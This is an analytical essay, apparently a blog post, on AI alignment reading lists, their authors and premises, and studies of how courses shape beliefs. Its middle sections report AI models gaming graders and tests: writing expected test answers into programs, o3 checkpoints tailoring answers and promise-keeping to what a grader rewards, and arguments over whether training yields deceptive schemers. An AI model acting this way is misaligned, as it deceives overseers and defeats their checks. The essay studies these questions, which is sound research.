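The first readings in week 3 describe how misaligned AGI might cause a catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon make the case for an intelligence explosion. Christiano describes two ways disaster could come before any explosion, one starting from outer misalignment and the other from inner misalignment. Each list also includes a text on why a misaligned system might deceive people during training, by Hubinger and colleagues in the 2021 list and by Steinhardt in the 2022 list.

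Here the syllabus did contain a serious dispute. The optional readings for 2022 include the long argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano over whether progress would be abrupt or continuous. Ngo told readers that the two were closer than they seemed, since Christiano also expected self-improving AI to eventually bring incredibly rapid growth. The syllabus also includes a paper by Hanson, who thinks an intelligence explosion is less likely than a new era in which the economy doubles every few weeks. Ngo noted in introducing it that this view still supports the broader claim that progress will speed up enormously. Both comments are reasonable, but someone who read all of these pieces would have found few reasons to doubt that broader claim, even though the pieces differed on how the change would happen.

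Weeks 4 to 6 of the 2022 list cover solutions, most of which are ways for people to supervise AI systems. Week 4 covers behavioural cloning, in which a system learns to copy what people do, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of its behaviour determine the reward. Neither is enough if a task is too hard for people to judge, so week 5 covers methods that break tasks into easier pieces. In iterated amplification, for example, a person and several copies of an AI system work together on a hard problem, and the next system learns from their combined answer. In debate, which Irving helped invent, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides who won. Week 6 is on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

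The readings openly discuss the weaknesses of these methods. Christiano argues that working out what people value is probably too hard for the methods of week 4. Beth Barnes and Christiano report problems that emerged when people tried debate. In his summary of week 5, Ngo wrote that there were better reasons to expect its methods to scale up than there were for ordinary machine learning, but that they had been tested less, and that no technique yet had both advantages.

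None of this criticism addresses the choice to put technical supervision at the centre. The syllabus made that choice more through the order of its topics than through any reading that compared it with alternatives such as not building AGI or slowing it down. It was a natural choice for a course aimed mainly at future technical researchers, and a separate governance course ran alongside it. Governance filled week 7 of the 2021 list, with four core readings. In 2022 it had two core readings and shared the week with careers and agent foundations, which is research into mathematical theories of how an AI system should reason about a world it is part of.

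### Who wrote the core readings?

Three people wrote half of the core readings in the first three weeks of the 2022 list. Ngo, who also compiled the list, wrote three, and Christiano and Steinhardt wrote two each. Of the 23 core readings in weeks 4 to 7, Christiano wrote or co-wrote four and Ngo one. Chris Olah, who works on interpretability, and Scott Garrabrant, who works on agent foundations, wrote or co-wrote three each.

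| Core readings | 2021 list | 2022 list |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | 12 | 14 |
| Of these, by Ngo, Christiano or Steinhardt | 3 | 7 |
| Weeks 4–7 | 16 | 23 |
| Weeks 1–7 | 28 | 37 |
| Of these, with one of that year's five most frequent names | 13 | 18 |

(The 2021 figures count a choice of readings on inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring people's goals from their behaviour, as one item.)

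Over the whole course, the five most frequent names account for slightly under half of the readings in both years. But the opening argument came to rely more on a few writers, and Ngo's share of it rose from one text in twelve to three in fourteen. At least one of the additions was understandable, since Ngo had looked for a good text on goals in 2021 and not quite found one.

Counting authors is only a rough way to judge how independent the readings are. The lists shorten most groups of authors to "et al.", which hides, for instance, that Christiano also co-wrote the debate paper. A five-minute blog post counts as much as a 35-minute paper. Participants in 2022 had to read only one of three posts on agent foundations, two of them by Garrabrant, so they could finish the course with 35 core readings rather than 37.

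A more basic problem is that we can't tell from the authors' names whether the texts would be wrong about the same things. Different authors aren't always independent sources. Soares, Muehlhauser and Garrabrant all worked at MIRI, and several of the papers in weeks 4 and 5 came from OpenAI, where Ngo worked in 2022. Another piece by an author already on the syllabus can also add variety. Without Christiano's piece, the intelligence explosion would have been the only detailed route to catastrophe in week 3. Replacing his piece with a new author's essay arguing for the intelligence explosion would have improved the author count but narrowed the range of ideas in the course.

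### Invitations to disagree, and what was missing

Ngo did ask participants to question the argument. In a week 1 discussion prompt, he asked for the most plausible ways the hypothesis that people will eventually build AGI with transformative effects could be false, and how likely they were. In week 3, participants considered whether it was reasonable for most of the readings to assume deep learning, and how much a change of paradigm would undermine those readings. For the final project, they could criticise a reading, or pick a belief their own research plans depended on and review the evidence for it.

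But no core reading in either year argues that the danger from misaligned AGI is small. Participants who wanted to defend that view in the discussion had to rely on what they already knew, or on the few sentences Soares gives each opposing view. Ngo also told participants that they didn't need to think about the prompts in advance.

One exercise shows how the syllabus could include an objection but give it little consideration. Some critics say that the idea of general intelligence is meaningless, citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method beats all others across every possible problem. The exercise presented this objection and answered in the next sentence that intelligence need only be general across problems that are plausible in a universe like ours. It then asked participants for three ways in which those problems are narrower than the set of all possible problems.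 The answer is a good one, but the exercise had participants practise defending it instead of assessing the objection.

The lists also leave out several subjects. Bias in AI systems, surveillance and unemployment have no core reading of their own. Deliberate misuse comes up in week 7, in Allan Dafoe's overview of governance and in a prompt for participants to compare it with other risks. Human psychology, which Irving thought the field needed, appears mainly in the experiments on debate and in optional readings about people's biases. The adaptation of the earlier syllabus had an optional reading on how to share the world with digital minds, but the 2022 list had nothing on the moral status of AI systems. Seven weeks can't cover everything, and some of these subjects have their own courses.

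The opening premises stayed in the syllabus after Ngo's version. In the first unit of BlueDot Impact's 2023 course, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Sutton's essay became optional, but Soares's four claims, Ngo's essay and the case for an intelligence explosion remained core readings.

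## How have the premises taught to newcomers held up?

Critics have disputed several ideas in the standard readings, and four are specific enough to compare with events in 2025 and 2026: that AI will leap suddenly to superintelligence, that a trained system's goal is to get reward, that training will probably produce a deceptive system because there are so many ways for a system to be deceptive, and that the computing power for AGI would probably be within reach in four decades.

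These four premises are a biased sample. They were included because somebody challenged them, so they can't show what fraction of the syllabus was wrong. The sample leaves out premises that nobody thought to question, and most of those that held up, because few people write long essays about them. Sutton's claim about computing power, for example, was core reading in 2022 and has held up very well.

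### A sudden jump to superintelligence

In the classic story, which newcomers knew from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, an unremarkable AI starts improving itself and far surpasses human ability in perhaps days or weeks. Ngo's core reading on this was Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 case for an intelligence explosion. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an optional reading, Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that progress would speed up continuously. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it, and people will already be using that one. Under a test he proposed, the world economy should double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

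AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines how often other technologies have made sudden leaps. It reports that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare. It finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

KR's example comes from Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), which calls the leap to AGI "sudden emergence" and the leap beyond it an "explosive aftermath". People who conflate the two tend to assume that each implies the other. Garfinkel thought sudden emergence was less likely than an explosive aftermath. The distinction matters for safety because if AGI emerges gradually, people have time to see weaker systems misbehave and learn from it, even if an explosive aftermath follows.

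So far AGI has not emerged suddenly, from an obscure project or anywhere else. Companies have released a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and more than a billion people have watched it happen. Scores on a single test can still leap, as when OpenAI's o3 raised the best result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%. The best score reached about 41% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

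The explosive aftermath looks more plausible than it did in 2020. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them now expect that in 2027 there will be AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from growing.

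A doubling is far short of an explosion. It is the start of the feedback loop that Muehlhauser and Salamon described, and something could still slow that loop. The world economy also hasn't begun to double in four years, so Christiano's test is still open. But anyone who rejected the whole idea in 2020 because Garfinkel had criticised part of it would have rejected the part that now looks strongest.

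Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed, and knew the classic texts very well. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) brought the criticism to a wider audience in July 2020, half a year before the first round of the Cambridge course. It had little effect on the reading list. At the end of 2022 Garfinkel's report was not even among the optional readings, and the case for an intelligence explosion stayed in the core readings through the 2023 course. The core readings did include Christiano's two slower, more gradual routes to catastrophe, but participants had to work out for themselves that the sudden scenario contained two separate claims.

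### Does a trained system want its reward?

Many people thought that a sufficiently intelligent system trained by reinforcement learning would come to want the reward itself and might seize control of whatever produces it.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this gets the mechanism wrong. Reward strengthens whatever the network was doing just before the reward arrived. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button each time it succeeds. This strengthens the network's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened any thought about pressing it, so the robot has no particular reason to want to press it. A robot that cares about tidying would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it could change the robot into one that no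 longer tidies.

Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that want reward, because this selection favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If a robot gets reward only on reaching a certain spot, and that spot is the only red thing in the room, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the spot and for reaching red things. Like Ngo, Turner gives human evolution as an example.

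The alignment syllabus was only partly responsible for this premise. Turner quotes a standard reinforcement-learning textbook that describes the task as learning to "maximize a numerical reward signal", and admits to having "still believed it" despite writing a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning. By the end of 2022 Ngo was telling participants, much as Turner argues, that a trained system does not consult the reward function while it carries out a task, so its motives need not match that function exactly. An optional reading that week, on advanced agents that interfere with their own reward, was closer to the premise. A newcomer from machine learning might well have arrived with the mistake and been corrected by the course.

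Turner's essay soon needed qualifying. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, as the post *When is reward ever the optimization target* recounts. In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay was about "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of having it plan with a learned model of its surroundings. Turner had also acknowledged in the original essay that he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model, which is how companies came to build their leading systems. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and exams before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about the grader that are already there. Turner has since accepted this point and thinks direct pursuit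 of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still thinks training would not produce it by itself.

The best measurement so far came four years after the essay, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The researchers, most of them at the safety lab Apollo Research and the rest at OpenAI, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that tries to please its grader behaves just like one that tries to do its job. So the researchers gave the models beliefs under which pleasing the grader and doing the job required different actions.

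They made two copies of each version. They trained the first on invented articles and textbooks which implied that the graders reward one way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, called a list comprehension, while the developers prefer the ordinary way. The second copy read the opposite. They then counted how often each copy used comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader likes comprehensions − rate when the grader dislikes them

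If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 points. A model that favored neither party would score about zero, and one that favored the developers would score below zero.

The gap tended to widen from the early versions to the late ones. The gaps stayed small when the documents set users against developers and didn't mention the grader, so the models had not just become more obedient in general. Højmark and colleagues then tested a situation closer to what safety researchers care about, in which a model has promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can't finish its task without it. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. To check the method, they also measured a different model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on its tests. Its gap was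 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The study doesn't settle whether Turner was wrong. It counts a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, whatever the reason. Turner denied a narrower claim, that systems will come to value reward above everything else for its own sake. A model could also seek reward to protect some other goal, and the study's test can't separate the two cases. One of its examples does come close to what Turner thought unlikely, though. Someone asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model worked out that the grader rewarded even numbers and answered 4.

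The results come from one training run and from versions that no customer used, but they fit what people see in released systems. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely do things nobody asked for in order to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. So Turner was right that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce reward-seekers, but a reader who concluded that reward-seeking was nothing to worry about would have been wrong.

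Turner was as much an insider as Garfinkel. His paper on why many agents would seek power was an optional reading for the same week of the course.

### Counting the ways to be deceptive

Ngo introduced Bostrom's chapter by saying that "almost all goals" an AGI might develop would give it reasons to misbehave. The following week's core readings included Steinhardt's account of why a misaligned system might deceive people during training. Together, these two ideas suggest an argument that Carlsmith spelled out in a 2023 report on scheming, too late for either of Ngo's lists. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other ends later. A system needs a fairly specific goal to score well honestly, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because behaving well for now would serve nearly all of them. On this argument, there are many more possible schemers than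 possible honest systems, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the counting argument. A network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition learns to add numbers it hasn't seen. Yet there are 100 million such sums, and nearly all the functions that get those 992 right get most of the others wrong. By the counting argument's reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that has memorised its examples and can't add.

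Bad networks are possible too. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of these lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, yet ordinary training somehow misses them. Counting possibilities is therefore a poor way to predict what training will produce unless each possibility is about equally likely, and they clearly aren't. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

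Carlsmith had told them that he relied more on a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is some reason why training would avoid them all. Belrose and Pope thought that their parody also worked against this version, since people once felt the same way about memorisation.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes made the most damaging reply. Byrnes agreed that nobody should count all possibilities equally, but argued that once you give simpler ones more weight, counting correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. It can still predict schemers, because testing a network on more sums will expose a wrong rule for addition, but more tests don't rule out a capable schemer, which gives the right answers on every test whatever its goal. Byrnes conceded that deception takes extra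 computation, which counts at least slightly against it, and that the counting argument is very weak if scheming isn't a realistic option for a system.

One reviewer on LessWrong, who had given the critique a "very grudging +9" for its core point, cut the score to +1 because of Byrnes's comment. But the same reviewer continued to argue from a different example. The game-playing system that ran past its coin, which participants read about in week 2, learned to go for the coin once researchers moved it around in only a couple of per cent of training games. It could have learned astronomically many strange rules from those few games, but it learned the intended one. Another commenter answered that under any sensible weighting, the outcomes people don't want still far outnumber those they do. They did not settle the question, and a post called *Counting arguments in AI safety* was still discussing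 it in May 2026.

The evidence from current systems doesn't clearly favour either side. When models misbehave, they mostly do so to score well. That goal is closely related to training and doesn't look like a random draw from a huge space of possible goals, which fits Belrose and Pope's argument, but it is also not a goal the developers wanted. And a model that pleases its grader because its goal is a high score behaves, for now, exactly like one that pleases its grader while waiting to pursue a different goal. This is Byrnes's point again, and Højmark and colleagues designed their measure to cover both cases without separating them.

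The critique appeared about five years after Hubinger and colleagues' paper on deceptive alignment, which was core reading in 2021. By then Ngo's version of the syllabus was no longer in use. I know of no record of whether Belrose or Pope took the course, but they quote Carlsmith by page number and discuss Hubinger's paper in detail. Turner opens the essay on reward by crediting many conversations with Pope, who had challenged Turner's assumptions, so the two essays aren't independent criticisms.

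### AGI within four decades

Ajeya Cotra made the forecast that Karnofsky summarised for week 1. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, asked Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a network as large as a human brain with the methods of 2020, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how much computing power someone could afford to buy each year. Under this method, human-level AI becomes feasible once someone can afford the computing power required. Cotra's central estimate was around the 2050s, with a wide range on either side.

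The largest error was in the second quantity. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become roughly 30% more efficient each year, but in leading AI systems the figure turned out to be about 200%, which means efficiency roughly tripled each year. Because these gains compound, after five years the same training run would need about a quarter of the original computing power at the 30% rate, but less than half of one per cent at the 200% rate.

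Most of Cotra's figure came from one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, the only study of its kind at the time. They measured how much less computing power it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. That was an old and fairly easy task, and progress on the hardest tasks was much faster. The same paper was an optional reading in week 1, so a participant who checked the forecast against it would have found that they agreed, because the forecast was based on the paper's number. Ngo also noted, accurately, that Cotra's results were fairly consistent with a 2017 survey of AI researchers. That looked like independent support, but the researchers had also expected too little progress.

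Yudkowsky, who wrote the oldest part of the field's reading, criticised the method at length in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to what a machine would need, and he expected AGI sooner than the report implied. Karnofsky agreed with many of the complaints but still found the report useful, as the title of his *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) suggests. The sentence in the syllabus has held up well as a bound, since an AGI in 2030 would arrive "within the next four decades". But probably few of the participants who read those words were picturing 2030.

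Cotra revised the forecast quickly. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. She said the change came mostly from thinking more and talking to people, and much less from events. Some readers have since suspected that social pressure shaped the original forecast, because a foundation's report predicting AGI within a decade would have sounded absurd in 2020. This is possible, but Cotra did not have several studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The list from the end of 2022 kept the older summary, which was still technically compatible with the new date.

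By November 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reported that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) credits the Bio Anchors report with predicting the AI boom and being right about most of the assumptions its critics had attacked. But the report's date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The model taught in the syllabus was therefore mostly sound, but one of its numbers was very wrong.

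### Why the reading list can't take all the blame

People who had probably never heard of Cotra's report underestimated the pace of AI progress even more than people who took the course did, so the report may not be why course participants underestimated it.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and had made many forecasts himself, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. The general public did worst, along with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

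| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
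| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

If the reading list had caused the error, people who hadn't read it should have been closer to the truth. Few superforecasters can have taken an alignment course, and the general public hasn't, yet both groups made the same mistake by a wider margin. The error must have had a wider common cause, and Todd's account of his own misses suggests two mistakes that anyone could make without having read about alignment. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a test score growing at a steady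 rate takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

This also limits how much outside opinions can help a group. In the earlier model of correlated error, one outsider helped a lot because the outsider's errors were unrelated to the group's. On the speed of AI progress, the most obvious outsiders to consult were superforecasters. Their errors were in the same direction as the experts' and larger, so averaging in their forecasts would have made the answer worse.

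Todd's comparison can't show that the readings helped, though. Nobody has separated the "AI experts" who took the course from those who didn't, and people who already expected fast progress were more likely to go into AI safety. The comparison also covers only predictions about how fast AI advances. Claims about goals or scheming made up much more of the syllabus, and nobody can yet score them in a similar way.

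"Almost everyone" is also a little strong. In one survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI found only one bad miss in the survey, a cybersecurity test on which AI did 20 percentage points better than predicted. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by forecasters steeped in the alignment literature, predicted faster progress than occurred. When two of the forecasters graded it in February 2026, they put actual progress on its numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later raised this to about 75% on a preliminary analysis, and Todd puts it at 70–90%. Cotra's report, which came out of much the same literature five years earlier, missed in the opposite direction.

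## Does a course change what people go on to judge?

Graduates of an alignment course may think alike because the course influenced them, meaning that they would have judged differently without it. Selection could also explain the similarity, if people who already leaned towards a view were more likely to take the course or to stay in the field afterwards.

Selection alone can produce a lot of agreement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students are worried about AI. A course attracts 60 of the worried students and 40 of the others, and changes nobody's mind. Afterwards, 50 of the worried graduates and 10 of the others find work in the field. So 83% of the graduates working in the field are worried, compared with 20% of the original students. An outsider would probably conclude that the course made them worried.

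The remedy depends on whether the readings or selection made people's judgments similar. If the readings did, different readings would change judgments differently. If selection did, a new syllabus might achieve little, because the people with the missing opinions either left or never applied.

Selection could easily have affected the early rounds of AGI Safety Fundamentals, since most participants had already read a book or a few posts on the subject. But a book may also have inclined some of them towards the course, in which case the common cause is still something they read, just not on the syllabus.

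### Training and the people who choose it

Opioid prescribing by American doctors shows how hard it is to separate a school's influence from its selection of students. General practitioners who trained at Harvard write an average of 180 opioid prescriptions a year, according to Princeton University (2017). Those from the second- to fifth-ranked medical schools write 233, and those from the seven lowest-ranked schools write nearly 550. The country would have had 56.5% fewer opioid prescriptions if every general practitioner had prescribed like Harvard's graduates, according to ASHEcon's *Opioid prescribing differences by medical school rank*.

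But medical schools choose their students, and doctors from different schools may end up with different patients. Schnell and Currie (2018), in *Addressing the Opioid Epidemic*, used national prescription data from 2006 to 2014 and still found a gap between graduates of different schools who had the same specialty and worked in the same place. They conclude that education caused some of the gap, which leaves open how much. Medical school also takes years and teaches a whole profession, so it is a poor guide to what a voluntary course of 25 to 40 hours can do.

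Studies of school textbooks avoid much of the selection problem, because pupils rarely choose their textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010 nearly all of China's provinces introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, but not all in the same year, so pupils who started a year apart in the same province could study entirely different books for three years. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had grown up in 29 provinces. They tested whether opinions differed more between the last pupils to use the old books and the first to use the new ones than between the same year groups in other provinces. Government documents had set out which attitudes the new books should instil, so the researchers knew which direction of change to expect.

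Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These opinions shifted by about 10–20% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. That is enough to move a student from the middle of a line of 100 people to about 54th to 58th place. The students had left high school up to four years earlier, so the effect lasted beyond the course.

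The textbooks did not have every effect the government wanted. Students' sense of national identity barely changed, and their support for protecting the environment, if anything, fell slightly. Trust in banks, charities and people in general stayed the same, which suggests that the books changed opinions about officials in particular.

Only 18.6% of the students whom Cantoni and colleagues invited answered the survey. The researchers later took paper questionnaires to the dormitories and got answers from 347 students who had ignored the first survey. The results for these students were in the same direction as those from the first survey on eight of twelve measures. Some students may also have learned which opinions to express without adopting them, although the survey was confidential and their answers varied widely.

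A compulsory three-year course with an important exam at the end is very unlike a BlueDot course. But pupils said their teachers' methods had hardly changed, so the study comes close to isolating the effect of changing the readings. Knowing where a text comes from evidently doesn't cancel its effect, since the pupils had internet access and knew that the Communist Party had a political interest in what they read.

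### Short courses

A two-week economics course for American federal judges is a closer match. Henry Manne, a leading figure in the movement to apply economics to law, ran it from 1976. Companies and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. The organisers paid for judges to stay at a beachside hotel, and judges could bring their families. Lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

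Judges chose whether to take the course, so Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, left out those who never attended. They compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the decisions of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which helped the comparison. The year in which a judge attended was also partly luck, because for about a decade the course had more applicants than places and took people in the order they applied. The data covered about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences.

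After the course, appeal judges' written opinions used about 0.3 standard deviations more economics language. These judges also voted against federal labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often, a shift of about half a standard deviation. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

The result on prison is the most interesting one for syllabus designers, because the course did not emphasise criminal law. Economic reasoning could also have supported either harsher or lighter sentences, since harsher ones may deter crime but prison is expensive. The judges seem to have learned a general way of thinking and applied it to a subject the course had hardly discussed. The course also taught statistics, but the judges' use of statistical language stayed flat or fell. If AI courses work similarly, their graduates' judgments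 could be correlated even on questions that no reading covers.

The organisers invited economists from both left and right. But George Priest, who taught on the course regularly, recalled that the liberal economists had to teach topics they didn't know well, and "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". Counting the left-wing and right-wing lecturers would have made the course look more balanced than it was, and counting the authors on an alignment syllabus could mislead in the same way.

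The estimated effect on votes is large but uncertain. In three of the four main analyses, votes were already shifting in the three years before a judge attended, so some judges may have signed up because their opinions were changing. The early shift disappeared under several further checks, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot fully rule out this explanation. The effect on language faded in the long run. Manne's centre also kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, so later contacts may have contributed to the changes. Studies of AI courses would face the same problem, because graduates often go on to fellowships, conferences and jobs with like-minded people.

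Like BlueDot's participants, the judges were adult volunteers who studied a general framework for a short time. But the judges met in person, had famous lecturers and presumably studied for many more hours. The study also can't show how the course would have affected judges who never wanted to go, just as a study of BlueDot's applicants would not cover people who find the subject silly.

The best evidence on the format of an AI reading course, reading a text and then discussing it in a small group, comes from philosophy classes. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside by discussion group. About half the groups read a ten-page article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film. The others did the same with an essay on giving to charity.

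In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer had expected one.

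Assignment was close to random for most students in the spring classes but more haphazard in the autumn. All the teaching assistants who led the discussions on meat were vegetarians, and the students had no assigned reading on the other side. The share of students who agreed with the article's conclusion ranged from 27% to 59% across the nine assistants. Part of that range must be chance, but it suggests that the discussion leader may matter about as much as the text. If so, a facilitator's errors in an AI course would be shared within one small group. They could spread further if the facilitators all learned from the same syllabus, as many of AGI Safety Fundamentals' early facilitators did.

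Readings can also turn people against the view they argue for. The charity essay, by Singer himself, argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries while people are dying of poverty. Students who had just studied it were less inclined to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some resented the challenge, or that the essay had made clear how much they would have to give up.

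In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), 730 students read the article on meat, and this time the teaching assistants had a variety of diets. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not the students saw a film of factory farms. There was no untaught group for the opinion questions, so this is only a before-and-after comparison. The receipts, which did have a comparison group, again showed a fall in meat purchases.

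The pandemic stopped the researchers from checking whether the change lasted a year. They describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues in ten economics classes at Occidental College. Meat purchases fell by about four percentage points after a lesson on climate and health, then gradually returned to roughly the old level by the end of the year.

Other classes may have smaller effects. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because students' opinions about it were unstable and most philosophers who write about it lean the same way. They note that studies of business and medical ethics teaching tend to find modest effects or none. Philosophers who specialise in ethics, who have presumably read the most about it, behave no better than other professors on measures such as giving to charity and returning library books. An alignment course could still have a large effect, because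 a newcomer's opinions about inner alignment are probably even less settled than a Californian student's opinions about meat, and the course lasts weeks instead of 50 minutes.

### From a change of opinion to a correlation

A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation sounds harmless, and in one person it would be. In a group it can matter a great deal, because averaging doesn't remove a shift that everyone shares. In the earlier invented example, the syllabus error was typically half as large as the personal errors, and 100 people were worth 4.8 independent judges. The same calculation works for any size of shift. If *s* is the size of the shared error, measured in standard deviations of the personal errors, then

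effective number = (1 + *s*²) / (*s*² + 1/100)

| Shared error (*s*) | Where a shift of about this size occurred | What 100 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Chinese textbooks, low end (Cantoni and colleagues) | 50.5 independent judges |
| 0.2 | Chinese textbooks, high end (Cantoni and colleagues) | 20.8 |
| 0.35 | Belief that factory-farmed meat is unethical (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | 8.5 |
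| 0.5 | Judges' votes against agencies (Ash and colleagues) | 4.8 |

If an alignment course shifted its graduates' opinions by only as much as the weakest effect in the table, and the whole shift was a mistake, the judgments of 100 graduates would still be only about as informative as those of 50 independent people.

The table treats every shift as an error, but a course can also move people towards the truth. We can't tell from the three studies which happened, because there are no established right answers about the ethics of meat or the merits of Chinese democracy. There is a hint that the judges improved, since Ash and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges with economics training had fewer of their antitrust decisions appealed. The studies also measured variation in opinions, which is only a proxy for variation in errors. The figures are best read as the damage a shared mistake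 would do if it were as large as the shift.

### What is known about alignment courses

No alignment course appears to have published its participants' answers to the same questions about AI before and after the readings. BlueDot's follow-up of the 2022 cohort tracked careers rather than beliefs, and either can change without the other.

A simple before-and-after survey also wouldn't show how much of any change was due to the course. Someone taking a course in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, might have become more worried about AGI even without doing the assigned reading.

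Participants report different effects. A reading on the syllabus made the early participant less sure that any AGI must have large-scale goals, an assumption that popular introductions had helped to create.

Other newcomers have found that reading didn't give them a view. A data scientist who helped organise an effective altruism group in Finland struggled to understand why others were so worried about AI, worked through the arguments and materials to form an opinion, and still had no coherent one. A software engineer with a similar experience said that much of their uncertainty came from not knowing what machine learning experts thought. Another newcomer found that the more they learned about AI safety, the less they felt they had principled views of their own on questions such as when transformative AI would arrive.

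These accounts come from a few people who chose to write about their doubts, so they don't show how common the experience is. But they do show two ways a reading list could make a field look more unanimous without persuading anyone. Some unconvinced readers leave, and nobody counts them. Others stay and adopt the experts' opinion, so the majority grows without anyone new having judged the question independently.

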